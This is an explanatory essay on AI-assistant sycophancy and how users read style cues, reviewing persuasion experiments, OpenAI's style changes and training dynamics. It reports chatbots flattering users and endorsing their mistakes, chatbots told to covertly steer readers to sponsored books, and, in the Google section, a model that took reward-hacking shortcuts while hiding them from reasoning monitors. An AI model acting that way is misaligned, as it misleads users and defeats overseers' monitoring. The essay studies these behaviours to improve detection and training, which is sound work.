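Investigators, like users of AI assistants but unlike readers of headlines, talk with the speaker and often never find out for certain whether a particular statement was true. An investigator who suspects almost everyone will catch most of the liars, and may remember those cases as proof of skill. A user who distrusts every flattering answer could become confident in their own judgment in the same way.

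The comparison is limited because someone lying to the police usually tries to hide the lie, whereas an assistant may flatter people without meaning to deceive them.

### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people become suspicious of an assistant that is trying to correct them. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. Two of these beliefs were that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a US citizen.

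Participants had a short conversation with ChatGPT about one of their beliefs. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence. Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Some of them also saw information about political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The photographs and the facts about Altman were real.

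Without a message, participants' agreement with their mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the message about training data and by 0.86 after the stronger version with Altman. The stronger version reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 40%. It also cut the share of people who completely gave up their belief from 34% to 22%.

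The general notice about AI bias had no detectable effect. This resembles Campbell and Kirmani's finding that reminding people of persuasion tactics in general did not make them suspicious of a particular salesperson. The partisan messages gave people a specific reason to doubt ChatGPT and a likely direction for its bias.

People who saw the stronger message wrote more than the others and argued with ChatGPT more. A user who challenges an assistant may therefore appear to be checking carefully while defending a mistake.

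Suspicion also spread a little beyond the conversation. People who had seen the stronger message were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20) and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (d = −0.10). Darke and Ritchie found that deceived consumers' distrust spread more broadly, but the ChatGPT users hadn't caught it in a lie.

Every participant received corrections meant to be truthful, so the experiment measured only the rejection of good content. DISARM's chatbot was always manipulative, so that study measured only the rejection of bad content. Its labels removed about 78% of the chatbot's influence, while the stronger partisan message removed 28% of ChatGPT's. The difference might mean that suspicious people resist bad advice more than good advice, or it may just reflect the strength of the warnings, since DISARM labelled manipulative phrases throughout the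 conversation and DiGiuseppe and Robison gave one message at the start.

### Suspicion of a source and suspicion of a style

The 28% figure does not estimate how much good advice people would reject after learning to recognise flattery, because the partisan messages concerned ChatGPT's training and owner, not its wording. Those messages gave anyone who believed them a reason to doubt whatever ChatGPT said about politics, however plainly worded, and a person who notices only that an assistant praises every question does not have that reason.

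Knowing about sycophancy should, if anything, have made these corrections more believable, because an assistant trying to please would have agreed that rent control works. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test this, but someone who has learned only that "AI can't be trusted" would probably dismiss the assistant's agreement and disagreement alike.

The news experiments also differ from ordinary use in what people judge. Participants usually gave each headline a single rating, so distrust of its wording affected the rating of the whole headline. An assistant's answer contains several claims, and a user can reject one, check another and use the rest. General suspicion may therefore be less of a problem for users who judge each claim separately than for those who accept or reject whole answers.

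News readers already tend to doubt true news too much, whereas many users of assistants seem to accept too much. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who disagreed with an AI adviser rejected only 29% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. Suspicion therefore has more room to help assistant users, but it would also make them reject many more right answers. If the people in those experiments got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they would have to reject about 37% of the right answers to reject half of the wrong ones. If 20 of 100 answers were wrong, they would reject about 4 more wrong answers and about 15 more right ones.

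Telling people which of their judgements were right may work better than making them warier. Seabrooke and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,558 people in which some did exercises with feedback after playing the game *Bad News*. Discernment improved very slightly in this group (d = 0.06), but not among people who only played the game. The feedback group also shifted less towards suspicion (d = 0.16, compared with 0.35). Seabrooke and colleagues suggest having people practise on many examples instead of learning explicit rules, since people can often tell true headlines from false ones without being able to explain how.

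## What happens when the familiar signs are removed

Users can learn from an assistant's flattery and stock phrases only while it keeps using them. Developers often change how their assistants write, partly because users complain. The effect on users depends on whether a developer removes only the wording or also the behaviour behind it, such as endorsing a user's mistake.

### Plain answers that are no more accurate

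In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 27.3% of the flattering answers were wrong, compared with 14.3% of the plain ones. Suppose the developer edits out the flattery and changes nothing else. Every answer now looks plain, and 200 of them are still wrong. Users who had learned how often plain answers were wrong would expect only about 143 errors.

If the developer instead trained the assistant to stop endorsing mistakes, and the 440 answers that used to be flattering became as accurate as the others, they would contain about 63 errors rather than 120. The total would fall to 143, and the users' added trust would be justified.

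| What the developer removes | Flattering answers | Wrong answers | Error rate users expect | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 440 | 200 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| The flattery only | 0 | 200 | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| The flattery and the extra errors | 0 | 143 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| The extra errors only | 440 | 143 | 20.0% | 14.3% |

Users couldn't tell from reading the answers whether the extra errors had gone, and would learn this only slowly from experience. To have a good chance of telling an error rate of 20% from one of 14.3%, a user would have to find out whether roughly 320 answers were correct. At 50 answers a year, as in the earlier example of learning from use, that would take more than six years.

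Losing the cue hurts some users and helps others. A user who carefully checked every flattering answer was catching 120 errors, and will now catch none if they still check only flattering answers. But a user who rejected flattering answers without checking them was making 400 mistakes, and now makes 200 by accepting everything.

### Hidden persuasion in a bookshop

An assistant can also hide persuasion because someone has told it to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five leading American and Chinese models, such as GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek v3.2.

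Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
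| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect. With open persuasion, people picked sponsored books nearly three times as often as with the search page, and there was no clear difference among the five models. Adding the warning and labels lowered the share from 61.2% to 55.5%, a small drop that could be due to chance.

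Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but also weaker. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open persuasion added 34.4 percentage points to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and hidden persuasion added 13.8. The detection score rose by 14.3 points with open persuasion and 5.9 with hidden persuasion. Both increases were about 60% smaller with hidden persuasion. The open version ran in January 2026 and the hidden one in February, with different recruits, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But the hidden version was also clearly less persuasive than the labelled one, which ran in the same experiment.

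In the open version, the models used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books and almost none of the others, a difference of 96 percentage points. This was an excellent cue, yet only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. Most apparently weren't using the cue, so removing it could do only limited harm. Those who did report bias could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting, with an average score of about 80%. When the persuasion was hidden, 14.6% reported bias and their average score was 68%.

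The tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Enthusiasm had no clear association, but it was so common that the researchers had little variation to analyse. The models chose their tactics during each conversation, so some readers may have both prompted more caveats and been easier to persuade. Still, readers might learn more by asking why the chatbot described the alternatives so flatly than by discounting its enthusiasm.

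When the chatbot hid its intent, it described sponsored books and other books more similarly. The gap in how often it used flat descriptions fell from 42 percentage points to 8, and sponsored books got 29 extra words instead of 67. It still added caveats to the other books more often than to sponsored ones, but that gap fell from 55 points to 38.

Salvi and colleagues studied deliberate selling, not a habit of saying "great question". They show that models can steer people without the most obvious signs, but they don't show that an ordinary assistant does so after a developer has trained it to stop complimenting users. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so choosing one wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who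 kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

### What OpenAI has changed

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company first changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives, then went back to an earlier version of the model. Going back should have removed whatever wording and behaviour the update had introduced.

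None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The update did well on general tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. Its account doesn't include figures for how often the model endorsed mistakes before or after the withdrawal.

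Many later changes were stylistic. The table lists some of them, taken from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Results announced with it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Warmer, with more phrases such as "good question" | No increase in flattery in internal tests |
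| January 2026 | More conversational by default | None |
| February 2026 | More measured tone, with the main point earlier | None |
| 3 March 2026 | Fewer caveats and less unprompted reassurance | Fewer false statements, nothing on agreement |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" | None |
| 28 May 2026 | Easier to read, with fewer long or heavily bulleted replies | None |

The August 2025 change brought back a familiar sign but, if the internal tests were sound, did not make the model more sycophantic. In that case, users who had learned from GPT-4o to distrust "good question" might have distrusted GPT-5 more than it deserved.

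GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March 2026, is the update most likely to have earned some extra trust. OpenAI reports that on questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it couldn't. If errors in the 1,000-answer example fell by the same proportions, the 200 errors would drop to about 146 with web search and 161 without it. The figure with web search is close to the 143 that would justify the users' added trust. But a model can invent fewer facts and still agree too readily with a user's bad plan, and OpenAI gave no figures on that.

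One of OpenAI's own examples suggests that a model can drop a reassuring phrase and still reassure the user in other words. A user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model's reply opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", which OpenAI calls unnecessary and unhelpful. The new model's reply omits that line but later includes "You might not be the problem" and suggests that dating there is harder for "high-quality people". In another example, about baseball, the new model still uses the "isn't just X, it's Y" construction. OpenAI chose these single replies to illustrate an improvement, so they don't show how common either habit was.

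Style and accuracy often change together, which makes it harder for users to know what a new tone means. *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 Instant in May as more accurate and more personal, with fewer gratuitous emoji. *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a June update focused mainly on conversation.

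OpenAI also addressed the behaviour itself in August 2026, when it updated the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.hu, reported in October that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when justified. These are aims, and measurement is needed to show how far the models meet them.

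On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes one such measurement, which Anthropic published for its assistant, Claude. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly in conversations where people wanted personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because the classifier checked more than tone, it should still count a calm endorsement of a bad idea as sycophantic. The breakdown by subject would also help users more than a general impression that Claude sounds warm or cool, although the classifier can make mistakes.

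### How raters can remove only the visible part

Users can object to an annoying phrase like "Stop. Take a breath." as soon as they see it, but they can only object to an error if they notice it. If developers train a model on these objections, it may stop using the phrase but keep making errors that users miss.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate them instead of improving their answers. In the standard idealised account of training on ratings, each kind of reply y becomes more or less common according to its reward r:

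$$p_{\text{after}}(y)=\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p_{\text{before}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The constant β controls how close the trained model stays to the original. In effect, training multiplies each reply's share by a factor that depends on its rating, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a user proposes something mistaken. Raters are tired of gushing, so gushing agreement gets a factor of 0.1. They can't see the mistake, and they still like to hear that the user is right, so plain agreement gets a factor of 2, while a correction gets 1.

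| Reply to a mistaken user | Before training | Factor | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing agreement | 30% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Plain agreement | 20% | 2 | 43% |
| Correction | 50% | 1 | 54% |

After training, 7% of the assistant's endorsements are gushing, down from 60%, but it still endorses the mistake 46% of the time, down from 50%.

The outcome depends on how raters judge plain agreement. If they rated it no higher than a correction, penalising gushing would also reduce how often the assistant endorses the mistake, to about 32%. If raters could spot the mistake, they would mark down both plain and gushing agreement, and the assistant would improve much more.

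OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update supports part of this explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is evidence that ratings can increase agreement, but not that later complaints led developers to remove only the wording. Developers also reward correct answers, and GPT-5.3 Instant seems to have become more accurate as its tone changed.

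Training a model on complaints about flattery might remove only the flattering wording and leave the model just as likely to endorse mistakes. A developer could test this by counting how often the model endorses mistakes, with and without praise, before and after the training.

### What happened when Google penalised the visible sign

Google saw a similar gap between a sign and the behaviour behind it in one of its training runs. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that reasoning for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In this run, the written reasoning also affected the model's rewards, so the model could lose reward by discussing a shortcut.

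Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

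If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would still have seen most of the shortcuts, but someone who counted hacking terms might have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

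In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google analysed a small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A drop in compliments or in written plans to take shortcuts is poor evidence that the underlying behaviour has become less common. Developers have more to lose from penalising open reasoning than users have from the loss of "great question", because a model's written plan to take a shortcut is strong evidence of a shortcut, while a compliment is weak evidence of anything.

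### Why developers should still remove flattery

Removing an assistant's flattery can be worthwhile even if its errors remain. If the flattery is unrelated to accuracy, users who check or reject answers because of it waste attention or lose good answers.

Flattery may influence people as well as warn them, as the conversations in the study by Jones and colleagues suggest. Users might discount a compliment if they notice it, but otherwise they might feel more inclined to agree. Half the participants in the interviews by Shi, Xiao and colleagues missed a chatbot's flattery, so removing it could protect more people from its influence than it would deprive of a warning.

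Plain prose should also be easier to check. Both versions of the credit-card answer at the beginning contain the same figures and advice, but the plain one has 45 words and the one with rhetoric has 71. The extra words give the user nothing to verify. Researchers haven't established how much time plain prose saves or whether it helps readers catch more errors, but Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them spot wrong answers.

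Not every kind of removal has these advantages. GPT-5.3 Instant also used fewer caveats. Many of the ones it dropped were unnecessary safety warnings, but deleting a caveat like "I'm not certain this applies in Scotland" to make an answer flow better could leave a user unaware of what to check.

### What could replace a style cue

A good replacement sign would be more closely related to accuracy than flattery is, and would stay so after further training. Statements of confidence could meet the first condition. Suppose the assistant says it is unsure about 250 of its 1,000 answers, and 100 of those are wrong. The other 750 also contain 100 errors. A user with time to check 100 answers would find about 40 errors by checking unsure ones, compared with 27 by checking flattering ones in the original example.

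Ordinary ratings could spoil this cue too, because raters mark down hedged answers. A developer could instead score confidence against questions with known answers. One common method, the Brier score, takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. If an assistant is right 60% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure, its average score is 0.33:

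$$0.6(0.9-1)^2+0.4(0.9-0)^2=0.33$$

If the assistant claims to be 60% sure, its average score is 0.24, and no other fixed claim would do better. It therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. This scoring works only for questions whose answers the developer can check, so it may not carry over to advice about a career or a marriage.

Percentages may also be clearer than phrases, because assistants hedge more in some languages than in others and "probably" may not indicate the same accuracy in each. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, which is a step towards useful statements of confidence. Whether those statements help will depend on how well they match the models' accuracy.

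The experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives reason not to rely on labels. A "Sponsored" tag identified the books the chatbot was promoting but not the flaws in its argument, and sometimes the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Labels that highlighted manipulative phrases had a much larger effect in the DISARM experiment, although that chatbot was pushing people towards harmful views, and the two studies measured different things. The detection score in the Salvi experiment's labelled group may also have been low simply because readers didn't consider openly declared sponsorship to be bias.

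Sources that users can check are more promising, if users do check them. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed one of the best defences. Outside the experiment, a reader could find an independent review in a minute.

More sources aren't always better, because users can't check dozens of them during a conversation. A single link beside the claim the conclusion depends on would probably help more than 20 at the end. OpenAI says GPT-5.3 Instant is less likely than earlier models to produce long lists of links, which could make checking easier if it keeps the important ones.

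New formats may make some answers easier to check. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT has been able to include diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working calculators in its answers since October 2026. With a calculator, the user with the credit-card debt could change the interest rates and see whether the £18 figure still holds. But a polished chart might become a new style cue and make a doubtful figure look more reliable than it would in a sentence.

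The best 2026 evidence for any of these replacements is for outcome feedback. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students took account of an adviser's record only when they had learned the correct answers. An assistant could provide some feedback by asking a week later whether a repair worked, or by telling users when it finds that an earlier answer was wrong.

The same experiments showed that feedback alone may still not help users spot the next error. Practising on a mix of right and wrong answers might better teach them to tell the two apart. Users would need to practise again after a major update, because what they learned about one version's errors might not apply to the next.
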